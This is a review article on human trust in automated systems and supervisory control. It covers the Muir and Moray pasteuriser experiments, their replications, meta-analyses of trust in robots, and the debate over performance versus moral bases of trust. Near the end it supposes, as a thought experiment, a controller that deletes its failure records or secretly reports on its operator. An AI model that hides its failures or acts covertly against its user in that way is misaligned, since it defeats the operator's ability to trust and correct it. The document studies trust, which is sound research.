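# Trust in Human-Machine Teams and Supervisory Control: Reliability, Predictability and Other Bases of Trust

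## Supervisory control and the meaning of trust in a machine

Trust in machines is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment fit together at work. Engineers and psychologists took it up in the 1970s and 1980s, as computers began to run aircraft, power stations and chemical plants that people had controlled by hand. The operator's job became watching an automatic system and repeatedly deciding whether to intervene. Researchers hoped that trust would explain these decisions, including why some people leave a faulty machine running while others switch off a good one. They have since applied the idea to robots, car autopilots and AI systems that work beside people as members of a team.

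### Supervisory control and human-machine teams

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person monitors it, sets its goals and can step in. The name comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to establish the term, and in 1983 he chaired a workshop on it for the US National Research Council. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), gives a strict definition in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself "closes a control loop". This means that the computer reads the process through sensors, acts on it through valves or motors, and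 reads it again without waiting for the person.

Heating milk in a dairy is a simple example of supervisory control. Milk flows through a heater that must kill bacteria without spoiling the milk. An automatic controller reads the temperature and sets the speed of the pump. An operator watches a screen and can switch the pump to manual control. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps, all of which occur here. The operator plans the day's run, instructs the controller by entering a target temperature, monitors the screen and adjusts the target slightly when necessary, intervenes by switching to manual if the temperature strays, and learns from the day, perhaps that the controller reacts late to a cold batch. Bainbridge (1983), writing on the problems that automation leaves to people, reduced the job to two duties: to check that the automatic system works correctly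 and, when it does not, to call a more experienced operator or take over.

In a large plant nobody can follow everything at once, so operators rely on trust where they have no time to check. An operator who doubts the controller will spend time checking its low-level functions, as Sheridan and Hennessy observe, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. One who has no doubts looks at the screen less often.

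A human-machine team consists of people and machines that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. In the dairy, the roles are fixed and the operator can overrule the controller at any moment. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report concerned largely with military work, instead describes teams whose members do not have complete control over one another and whose coordination emerges from their interactions rather than a set division of jobs. Their goals can also diverge. An AI system that draws on more information than the soldier working with it may act against the soldier's understanding of the goal, and lose the soldier's trust while performing well. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes Skyborg, a US Air Force programme that would send cheap autonomous drones ahead of piloted fighters to carry the sensors, so that the pilot depends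 on what the drones detect. Supervisory control and teaming can overlap. A pilot may supervise the drones as well as team with them, and some writers also call the person in supervisory control a teammate.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and compliance

The National Academies committee takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, whether human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose, here a tank of milk, and uncertainty means that the person cannot be sure of the outcome.

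Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* with colleagues and managers in mind. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This definition fits a pump controller less well, because it covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own, and because supervisory control exists so that the operator can monitor and intervene.

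The definitions also differ in where they place trust in the sequence from belief to action. Lee and See borrow this sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The dairy operator believes that the controller has held the temperature through the last forty batches, feels confident in it, intends to leave it on, and does so. Lee and See define trust as the confidence, while Mayer and colleagues place it closer to the intention. Both accounts separate trust from reliance, which is the final act of leaving the controller on.

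A person relies on a machine by leaving the task to it or acting on its output. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. An operator who trusts a pump's controller may still run the pump by hand out of pride in her own skill, and an overworked operator may leave the controller on without trusting it.

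Researchers who study alarms often use "reliance" in a narrower sense. Joachim Meyer, whose work Lee and See discuss, separated it from compliance. A person complies by acting when a warning sounds, and relies by taking no precautions while the warning system is silent. A night watchman complies when he runs to the boiler at the bell, and relies on the alarm the rest of the time, while he stays in his chair. Elsewhere, "reliance" commonly covers both.

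Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a machine that would justify trust, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that the operator's behaviour depends on perceived trustworthiness, so a good controller with a display that is hard to understand may be used no more than a bad one. They expected novices to distrust a new system at first, but they also cite evidence that relatively inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm when readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

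### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a machine does its task correctly, and experimenters usually set it as a percentage. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the machine will do, including how it will err. The two are different properties, but they are often correlated because a machine that is nearly always right is also easy to predict.

A drill that puts every hole two millimetres to the left of the mark has a reliability of zero. Yet the operator knows where each hole will fall, and can correct for the error by setting each mark two millimetres further to the right. A second drill that hits the mark ninety times in a hundred and puts the other ten holes anywhere is far more reliable, but nobody can predict which holes will miss.

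When errors come at random, a machine's predictability depends on its reliability. An operator who knows only the proportion *p* of correct results does best by always forecasting the likelier outcome, and that forecast is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The forecast succeeds 90% of the time for a machine that is right either 90% or 10% of the time, but only 50% of the time for a machine that is right half the time. An experimenter who cuts reliability from 90% to 60% by adding random errors therefore cuts predictability as well. Predictability can be higher if the errors follow a visible pattern. If a gauge reader is right 70% of the time and fails only when steam covers the glass, a person who has noticed this can foresee every failure, though the reliability is still 70%.

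People can predict what a machine will do without wanting it to happen. Sheridan and Hennessy divided the question of trust into whether an action's consequences are predictable and whether they are desirable, adding that people would at least like to foresee trouble they can't avoid. Mayer and colleagues go further, arguing that predictability can make people less willing to be vulnerable. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the punishment, and so keeps quiet.

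### Three lists of bases

A basis of trust is a kind of evidence about a machine that a person's trust depends on. Human-factors researchers drew their lists of bases from studies of trust between people, and three of these lists recur in the literature.

The oldest of these questionnaires, from *Trust Scale* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985), was developed with romantic couples. It has 17 statements about a partner, which people rate from −3 to 3. Five concern predictability, the consistency of the partner's behaviour. Five concern dependability, the qualities of character that warrant confidence when there is a risk of hurt, such as whether the partner would stay faithful even with no chance of being caught. The other seven concern faith, the confidence that the partner will go on caring in situations the couple has never met. One predictability item is about fear that the partner will do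 something disliked or embarrassing, so even those items do not measure foresight alone. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel called the original study seriously under-powered, with too few participants for firm results, and advised treating its findings as preliminary.

Mayer and colleagues list three qualities that make someone worth trusting. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. In their example, a benevolent mentor without ability may do real damage to a young employee's career, while a mentor with great ability and integrity but no attachment to the employee may use the employee's confession of mistakes to serve the company at the employee's expense. The three qualities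 can vary independently, and a lack of any of them can undermine trust.

Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines using performance, process and purpose, three bases of trust that Lee had worked out earlier with Neville Moray. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, and they place both reliability and predictability under it. Process is how the automation works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose is why the designers made it and whether people are using it for that. The dairy operator might trust the controller because of its temperature record (performance), because she knows which sensor it reads and how it responds (process), or because she knows that its maker built it for this kind of milk (purpose). Lee and See line up the three lists as follows.

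| What the evidence concerns | Rempel and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trusted party does | Predictability | Ability | Performance |
| How it goes about it | Dependability | Integrity | Process |
| Why it acts | Faith | Benevolence | Purpose |

The rows are loose groupings. The top row combines ability and predictability, but the boss who punishes messengers is predictable without being able. Lee and See put predictability under performance in their text but under process when they classify one older study.

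The bottom row changes meaning when the trusted partner is a machine instead of a person. Faith and benevolence concern that partner's motives. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, so a question about motives becomes a question about what engineers built a device to do. They allow that people may still attribute motives to a machine, especially as it becomes more sophisticated and begins to talk. In the short undated note *Automation*, Sheridan also looks beyond performance, naming familiarity, understandability and "explication of intention" as parts of trust in a machine, alongside reliability and robustness.

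### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but Rempel reserves that word for something stronger, the confident expectation of harm.

Trusting automation too much or too little can cause losses, and Lee and See give examples of both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. These cases directly show how people relied on the automation, but their trust is inferred.

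A person's trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide to when to rely on a machine. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones. If an operator's trust is 6 out of 10 for a controller that works half the time and 7 for a nearly perfect one, its resolution is poor. They also consider how specific trust is, meaning whether it applies to the pump controller or to the whole plant, and whether it changes with the controller's condition from one hour to the next.

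The National Academies committee points to conflicting results on whether calibrating trust improves how well an operator and a machine work together, though designers often treat calibration as the goal. Calibration makes no difference when the operator and the machine do well and badly on the same cases, because the operator then takes over cases they also handle badly.

### The standard experiment

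Most laboratory studies of trust in automation use a microworld, a simplified simulation that keeps the essential parts of a real system. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), an early and influential example, reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. It examines both their trust in the automation and their use of it.

1. The experimenter sets the machine's reliability, for instance by making an alarm correct on 90% of trials for one group and 60% for another, or by building a fault into a pump controller.
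2. Participants learn the task and work with the machine for some time, with points or output at stake, and see its successes and errors as they happen.
3. At intervals the experimenter asks them to rate their trust, on one scale or on several that follow the lists of bases.
4. The computer records how often they take over, or how much of the time they leave the machine in charge.

If the experimenter randomly assigned people to different levels of machine reliability and changed nothing else, a difference in trust between those levels must come from the machine's behaviour and not from the people. Takeovers are harder to interpret because a participant who switches to manual in the simulated plant no longer sees how the controller would have performed. An early loss of trust can therefore prevent the participant from seeing evidence that might have restored it.

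Many researchers take the results of such experiments to show what trust in a machine is based on. Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence that a system is reliable and able to do its tasks, and Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, state that they take a performance-centred view and expect no deception from the machine. Critics reply that people also judge whether a machine is honest, whether it acts ethically and whose interests it serves, and that an experiment that varies only reliability or predictability cannot detect the influence of anything else.

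## The view that trust follows how well the machine performs

Researchers who hold the performance view start from the operator's decision whether to rely on the machine. The dairy operator can leave the pump on automatic or take it over at any moment, so she needs to know whether the controller will handle the next batch. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) cites Riley's (1994) definition of trust as the operator's own estimate of the probability that the automation will be correct in its next action or decision. On this definition, the machine's record is the best evidence available, because it consists of past actions and decisions like the one the operator is trying to predict.

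### The case for judging a machine by its record

A short calculation shows how a record can support trust. Suppose the operator starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* good batches and *f* bad ones, the probability she should give to success on the next batch is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. After forty good batches in a row, this is 41/42, or 97.6%. One more good batch would raise it by about 0.06 of a percentage point, while a bad one would lower it by 2.3 points, roughly forty times as much. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises research showing that people's trust also falls more after failures than it rises after successes. An operator who loses confidence quickly after a rare fault may therefore be interpreting the record correctly.

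On this view, other facts about the machine matter only because they change the operator's forecast of its performance. An operator who learns that the maker designed the controller for cream, or that its sensor sits in a draught, has reason to worry because she now expects it to control temperature less well. If she had already watched it heat a thousand batches correctly under the same conditions, she could ignore both facts. The argument is weaker when conditions change. A summer's record is poor evidence of how the controller will perform in January with a frozen inlet pipe, and an operator who understands how it works may then forecast better than one who knows only its record.

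Some people who hold this view add that a machine has no motives to judge. In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja start with the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues list, which are ability, benevolence and integrity, and add predictability. They argue that only ability and predictability apply to computers, which have no feelings and no stake in the result. People may still look for good will in a machine, and Dreslin and Baweja's own data hint at this. Employees of a US national laboratory judged a language model's answers, and eight of them left 46 comments. Many comments concerned accuracy, but one person could not trust the model because earlier answers had been "wrong or creepy", and also worried about answers that were "true but intrusive", which a score for accuracy alone would count as successes.

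Soldiers' treatment of robots gives the performance view some support from outside the laboratory. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that promoted its robot, Sgt. Talon, and awarded it Purple Hearts for its work. By contrast, soldiers never used SWORD, a robotic system sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat, in the field. It was fully operational, but they did not trust it to work safely because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

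Experiments on decision aids give this view mixed support. Dreslin and Baweja review one by Yu and colleagues (2019), in which thirty people played quality inspectors at a glass factory. An automatic monitor, set to be between 30% and 90% accurate, advised them whether each glass was faulty. Trust began below the monitor's accuracy and gradually approached it, as the performance view predicts. Dreslin and Baweja also review five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) with more than 2,000 participants, who tended to follow a human forecaster even after seeing that an algorithm did better. In forecasts of air passenger numbers, the human's errors were 90% to 97% larger than the algorithm's. If trust were a fair estimate of success, these people should have preferred the algorithm. Dreslin and Baweja suggest that people may expect a computer always to be right and so judge its errors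 more harshly than a colleague's. If so, people still judge the algorithm by its performance, but by a higher standard than they apply to a person.

### Muir's theory of trust in machines

In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir set out the theory behind the most cited experiments on the subject. She combined Rempel and colleagues' work on couples with Barber's 1983 account of trust as a set of expectations. Barber held that people expect the natural and moral order to persist, and expect others to be competent in their roles and to meet their obligations, if necessary by putting someone else's interests before their own. Muir crossed these expectations with predictability, dependability and faith to form a grid. The part that concerns machines is roughly as follows.

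| What the person expects | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of the moral order | It acts decently | It is decent by nature | It will go on being decent |
| Technical competence | Its behaviour is predictable | It has a dependable nature | It will go on being dependable |
| Responsibility | It behaves responsibly each time | It has a responsible nature | It will go on being responsible |

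Muir gave the column headings more practical meanings for machines. Predictability is the consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will perform in future situations that its past behaviour does not cover. The theory allowed for decency and responsibility as well as competence, but Muir and Moray predicted that competence would describe trust in machines better than responsibility would, and tested the prediction.

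### The simulated pasteuriser

Muir and Moray used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee, who later reprogrammed it, describes how it works. Raw milk flows from a main vat through a pump to a heater, and a three-way valve directs it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator always controls the heater by hand, setting the flow and temperature of the steam. The pump has an automatic mode, but the operator can switch to manual and type in a flow rate. The goal is to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible while keeping the main vat from running dry.

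Muir and Moray built faults into the pump and its display. The pump could deliver a different flow from the one the operator requested, and the display could misreport the flow. Each could have no error, a constant error or a random error, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's copy, a constant error made the flow or the reading 10% too high. The original operators were six male engineering students. They trained until at least 80% of the milk leaving the main vat was properly pasteurised, and afterwards answered questions about the pump at intervals. The main items in Jieun Lee's version of the questionnaire, which operators answered by marking 100-millimetre lines, are below.

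| Quality | What the operator rates |
|---|---|
| Competence | How far the pump performs its function properly and produces the requested flow |
| Responsibility | How far the pump performs the task it was designed to do and maintains the system volume |
| Predictability | How far the operator can predict its behaviour from moment to moment |
| Dependability | How far the operator can count on it to do its job |
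| Faith | How far it will be able to cope with other system states in the future |
| Overall trust | How far the operator trusts the pump |

Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to an independent automatic component in the same plant. Operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

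The result about harmless faults shows that perceived ability and output can differ. A display that misreports the flow need not spoil any milk, because the operator can watch the temperature and the vats, but it shows her that something in the pump is wrong. Jieun Lee's two repetitions of the experiment show the difference between trust and output more clearly. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with a correct display and 75 with a randomly wrong one in the first repetition, and about 84 and 75 in the second, but the display had no reliable effect on output in either. A constant fault in the pump itself reduced output from 90% to 84% in the second repetition, but the accompanying fall in trust, from about 81 to 76, was not statistically significant. That analysis included only ten operators, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

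A wrong display may harm trust so much because the operator uses it to judge everything else about the pump. If the flow reading is unreliable, she cannot tell whether the pump is doing what she asked. In the second repetition, a randomly wrong display also reduced trust in the pump's control of the flow, from 81 to 69. This is consistent with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads within a component, but the first repetition did not show this spread.

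In the pasteuriser experiments, Jieun Lee did not reproduce the finding that competence predicts trust best. Responsibility predicted it better in eight of the nine plant versions in the first repetition and in seven of nine in the second. This does little to weaken the performance view, because the responsibility questions were also about performance. They asked whether the pump does its designed task and keeps up the volume, and left out Barber's idea of duty, which includes a readiness to put another's interests first. Ratings of competence and responsibility correlated at 0.79 in the first repetition, so operators largely treated them as the same thing.

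Interviews in the second repetition let operators answer more freely. After 11 of them had used the automatic pump for the first time, Jieun Lee asked what contributed most to their trust in it. Seven named achieving a high score, and four named understanding how the system worked. Both answers are about doing the job, though understanding the system falls under what Lee and See call process.

### The disputed order of faith, dependability and predictability

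Rempel and colleagues expected trust between partners to begin with predictability, move on to dependability and end in faith. Muir expected the same sequence for machines. At several stages of the experiment, Muir and Moray used regression, a statistical method, to find which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust. They found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor at the start, dependability later, and predictability finally.

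The reversed order makes sense on the performance view. An operator who is new to the pump has not seen how it performs, so she must give it some trust without evidence. After many sessions, she can base her trust on how it has behaved. Other researchers cited the result widely and built on it for about 25 years before Jieun Lee repeated the experiment.

| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee, first repetition | Jieun Lee, second repetition |
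|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students, 9 in the analysis | 6 female and 6 male engineering students, 10 in the analysis |
| Best predictor at first use of the automatic pump | Not among the stages compared | Dependability | Dependability |
| After the first training session | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |
| After the last training session | Dependability | Dependability | Faith |
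| In the plant without faults | Predictability | Dependability | Dependability |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |

In the first repetition, dependability alone accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in trust at every stage, and faith for between 26% and 69%. Jieun Lee had calculated that ten operators would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the early link between faith and trust that Muir and Moray reported. Twelve operators took part, but three let the main vat run dry and crashed the plant, which left nine. The second repetition used engineering students to match the original more closely, and dependability again came first at every stage but one. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. The atlas lists one attempt to replicate Muir and Moray, published by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records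 that it failed. That attempt is probably the published version of the first repetition.

The original sequence now has little support, but dependability's apparent lead over the other ratings is also hard to interpret. "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" means nearly the same as "To what extent do you trust the pump?", so the answers may agree strongly mainly because operators understood both questions in the same way. The ratings of predictability and dependability also overlapped so much at two stages of the first repetition that the regression could not cleanly separate them. With nine or ten people, a few unusual answers can decide which of several similar ratings comes first, and the original result came from only six.

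Jieun Lee suggests that people who have grown up with automation now start by depending on it, whereas operators in the 1980s needed faith. The later operators used the automatic pump much more, which fits this suggestion, but other differences could also explain the change. The later operators were Japanese, received no bonus for good performance and used a plant whose default settings may have differed from the original ones. Some noticed that the pump had faults but could not tell a control fault from a display fault. In a simulator of a partly automated car, Jieun Lee again found that dependability contributed most to trust. This suggests that the result is not limited to the pasteuriser, although the drivers answered questions adapted from the same questionnaire.

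### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The six operators in the 1996 study ran the pump by hand almost 90% of the time and still scored 97% on average. People this skilled may have little reason to use even a good automatic controller. John Lee and Neville Moray had examined this in 1994 with a simulated pasteuriser of the same kind, comparing operators' trust in the automatic controllers with their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. Operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to control the plant manually otherwise.

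Trust alone can be a poor guide to what operators do, because they compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in themselves. A skilled operator who rates the controller 8 out of 10 and herself 9 takes over the pump, while a beginner who rates the controller 5 and himself 3 leaves it on. Training can therefore reduce operators' use of automation without lowering their trust in it. This is consistent with the performance view, because both ratings are estimates of how well the controller or the operator will do the job.

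Jieun Lee's second repetition provides 90 comparisons for checking the rule, because ten operators rated both trust and self-confidence for each of nine plants.

| Rating of the pump and of oneself | Comparisons | Time with the pump on automatic | Manual pump adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust higher than self-confidence | 33 | 31% | 19 |
| Self-confidence higher than trust | 49 | 25% | 45 |
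| Equal | 8 | 18% | 22 |

The main contrast is in the expected direction, and people who trusted themselves more adjusted the pump more than twice as often. However, the difference in time on automatic is small, and the comparisons are not independent because each operator contributed nine. Many operators also had a fixed habit. In the first repetition, three ran the pump only by hand and three only automatically, regardless of the plant's faults.

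Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trusting the automation and using it. In Jieun Lee's two repetitions, the correlation was 0.31 and then 0.09, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the first repetition found the task difficult and told the interviewer they expected the automatic pump to score better than they could. This fits the 1994 rule, though Jieun Lee measured self-confidence only in the second repetition.

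### Effect sizes in research on robots

The pasteuriser experiments involved few people and one machine, whereas Hancock and colleagues pooled research on trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. They found 29 empirical papers, of which 10 contained usable correlations and 11 usable experiments. They sorted the influences on trust into robot, human and environmental factors, and divided the robot factors into performance (such as reliability, false alarms and failure rate) and attributes (such as personality, resemblance to a human and distance from the person). For experiments, the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, for which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

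| Influence on trust | Correlation | Papers | Effect in experiments (*d*) | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, all | 0.24 | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Human | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |

Performance has the largest effect by either measure, and Hancock and colleagues conclude that a robot's performance influences trust the most. Only two of the pooled experimental papers provided effects for performance, while eight provided them for attributes, so the counts don't support the simple explanation that performance leads because most researchers chose to vary it. In any case, extra studies make an average more precise without making it larger.

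Because so few experiments tested performance, its lead over attributes is uncertain. The two effects were similar, at 0.71 and 0.74, but the 95% confidence interval for attributes runs from 0.28 to 0.65, so the gap could be narrow. The correlations separate the two more clearly, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.43 for performance and −0.09 to 0.15 for attributes. But correlations are weaker evidence about causes, because someone who already likes a robot may rate both its performance and its trustworthiness highly.

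The size of an effect also depends on how much the experimenter varies each factor. Trust will probably differ more between a robot that fails half the time and one that almost never fails than between two robots that differ only in the shape of their eyes. A researcher who compared 95% with 93% reliability, and a friendly robot with a menacing one, might find the opposite. A ranking of pooled effects therefore reflects the particular changes that experimenters made, and may not match the importance of the underlying bases of trust.

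The sceptic still has grounds for a subtler suspicion, because a meta-analysis can't estimate the effect of something that nobody varied. Hancock and colleagues searched for papers on failure rate, false alarms, predictability, robot personality and many other topics, but their listed search terms include nothing about honesty, ethics or intentions. Their result that performance matters more than attributes therefore doesn't show whether performance matters more than honesty.

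The near-zero result for human factors needs similar caution because it comes from two experimental papers with very different effects, 0.01 and −0.88. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant, and list training, workload, self-confidence and attitudes to robots among the topics that need more research. They excluded decision aids, and many of the papers they included concern social or assistive robots, so their figures may not apply directly to pump controllers.

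### When operators cannot see the performance

An operator can judge a machine by its record only if she can see how well it is doing. This is difficult with a robot swarm, a large group of robots that move and act together. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020), people supervised a swarm as it searched for targets. The person directed the swarm, a search algorithm did, or the two shared control. People could not clearly perceive how well the swarm was performing, and tended to base their decisions on its physical characteristics, such as how it moved.

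Nam and colleagues then built these characteristics into a model of trust as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of moving to each new state depends on the current state and the action taken. The states included the factors that affected trust. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer operators' goals from their behavior, and used the result to predict trust. Compared with an existing model, theirs reduced prediction error by up to 39.6% under manual control, 36.5% under shared control and 28.8% when the algorithm was in control.

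A defender of the performance view could plausibly reply that people took the swarm's movement as a sign of its performance, but that sign may mislead them. A swarm could keep a neat formation while searching the same ground twice, or find most of the targets in a ragged one. With the pasteuriser, too, trust depended heavily on what the display showed. Designers who want trust to follow a swarm's performance may therefore need to show operators how much ground it has covered and how many targets it has found.

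## The view that reliability and predictability are not the only bases of trust

Critics of the performance view argue that people also trust or distrust machines on other grounds, such as whether a swarm would report its own failures truthfully and whose interests its designers had in mind. A better display can show an operator how much ground the swarm has covered, but it can't show her either of these.

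### Three charges

The criticism combines three charges, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Experimenters vary only a machine's reliability or predictability.
2. Their questionnaires ask only about reliability or predictability.
3. They then report a lower score on such a questionnaire as a fall in trust as a whole.

Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, an experimenter could program a robot to lie but ask participants only how reliable it is, or vary only its error rate but ask about both its reliability and its honesty.

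*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) makes the charge about experiments most directly. It says that automation researchers worry only about reliability and ability, and mainly try to improve trust by adjusting a system's performance to users' expectations or by telling users more about that performance. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) takes a milder version from a review by Malle and Ullman (2021). In this version, performance is central to research on automation, while the moral side of trust appears more often in research on people.

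In *Trust*, a survey of recent experiments with robots, Law and Scheutz (2019) advise researchers who study social trust to move away from scales that measure trust in a robot's performance. Their advice implies that such scales are common, but not that there are no others. The pasteuriser questionnaire in substance measures trust in performance, because even its items on faith and responsibility concern how well the pump will work. A widely used twelve-item scale by Jian and colleagues (2000) is less limited to performance, since its items roughly cover benevolence and integrity as well as ability.

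Law and Scheutz also come closest to charging that researchers pass off a reliability score as a measure of all trust, but their complaint is about vagueness. They found that researchers often do not make clear which type of trust they are studying, so readers can't tell what "trust" means in the results.

A researcher who varies only reliability can still measure its effect correctly. Suppose that trust *T* depends on a machine's reliability *r* and its perceived honesty *h*. A researcher who cuts reliability from 90% to 60% measures *T*(0.9, *h*) − *T*(0.6, *h*) at whatever level of honesty the participants assume. The experiment does not show how much trust would change if *h* changed. The effect of reliability may also depend on *h*. For example, an operator who believed that a controller was secretly designed to benefit a competitor would hardly trust it more after learning that it was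 very reliable. The researcher misreports the result only by using a questionnaire that measures beliefs about reliability and calling the result trust.

### Sincerity, ethics and good will

The critics' own account began with Ullman and Malle's 2018 proposal that trust in robots has both performance aspects, as in research on automation, and moral aspects, as in research on people. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, describe all trust as expectation. A person may expect another agent to be reliable or competent, and also to be sincere in its promises or to respect other people's interests. Each expectation has its own evidence, and events can weaken one without weakening the others.

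Malle and colleagues also explain why breaking a norm might badly damage trust. Norms commit people to acting in ways that benefit others, so someone who breaks one casts doubt on that commitment. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) similarly concludes from findings on robots that trust in them depends on more than perceived competence and reliability. It adds that research on reciprocity is still very limited.

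People may form moral expectations of a robot on poor evidence. Malle and colleagues report that facial and surface features such as eyelashes, skin and clothing lead people to infer that a robot can tell right from wrong. In one study they cite, people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that seemed to be delivering food. Yet they write that current robots are no better than a phone at keeping secrets. Their evidence supports a claim about people's trust in robots, but counts against the idea that the robots deserve it.

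A defender of the performance view can argue that honesty matters to trust because it affects forecasts of performance. Suppose that two controllers each heat 98% of batches correctly, but one records its failures and the other deletes them. An operator who discovers the deletions should trust the second controller less, because she can no longer believe the record on which she based her forecast. The critics therefore need a case in which misconduct leaves the forecast unchanged, such as a controller that secretly reports the operator's breaks to the manager but heats the milk as well as before. If she trusted it less for this, her trust would not be simply an estimate of whether its next action will be correct. The defender could reply that "correct" includes respecting the operator's interests, but that would concede the critics' main point that trust has bases other than reliability and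 predictability.

Law and Scheutz formally define trust as a relation between five things, *entrust*(*A*, *B*, *X*, *Y*, *t*), meaning that *A* entrusts *B* with behaviour *X* in context *Y* at time *t*. The behaviour *X* could be heating milk or telling the truth about a spoiled batch. On this definition, someone could call honesty a kind of reliability, but an experiment in which *X* is heating milk provides no evidence about trust in the machine to tell the truth.

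### A count of 33 robot studies

Law and Scheutz examined 33 experimental papers on trust in robots, published between 2018 and the summer of 2019, and distinguished performance-based trust from relation-based trust. Performance-based trust is trust that a robot is capable and reliable at its task without supervision, and it may also depend on how predictable and transparent the robot is. In relation-based trust, a person trusts the robot as a social agent, perhaps while emotionally vulnerable, and expects it to be sincere and ethical. A robot trusted only for its performance might do a critical job alone in a factory room, while one trusted only as a social agent might keep nursing-home residents company but would not be trusted to sort their pills.

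They classified each paper by the influence on trust it investigated. If a paper had a behavioural measure of trust, they separately classified it by what that measure could capture. The following counts come from their list of papers.

| Influence studied | Papers | Papers that varied it | Performance-based behavioural measure | Mixed measure | Relation-based measure | No behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
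| Performance | 11 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Relation | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 28 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 14 |

The charge that experiments on trust vary only performance is wrong for robots. Of the 28 papers in Law and Scheutz's review whose researchers varied a factor, 19 involved a social influence, either alone or combined with performance. The count is weak evidence about pump controllers and autopilots, because they searched for papers on human-robot interaction.

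The social influences studied also had little to do with ethics. In the seven papers that varied only relational factors, researchers changed things like the gender of the robot's voice, its facial expression, its similarity to the participant, or whether it considered a diner's preferences before suggesting a restaurant. None of them compared an honest robot with a dishonest one. The closest cases are in the mixed group, where Sebo and colleagues (2019) had a robot break a promise in a video game and Xie and colleagues (2019) varied a robot's intentions. A narrower version of the criticism therefore still holds, that researchers had rarely varied honesty or intentions even when they studied social trust.

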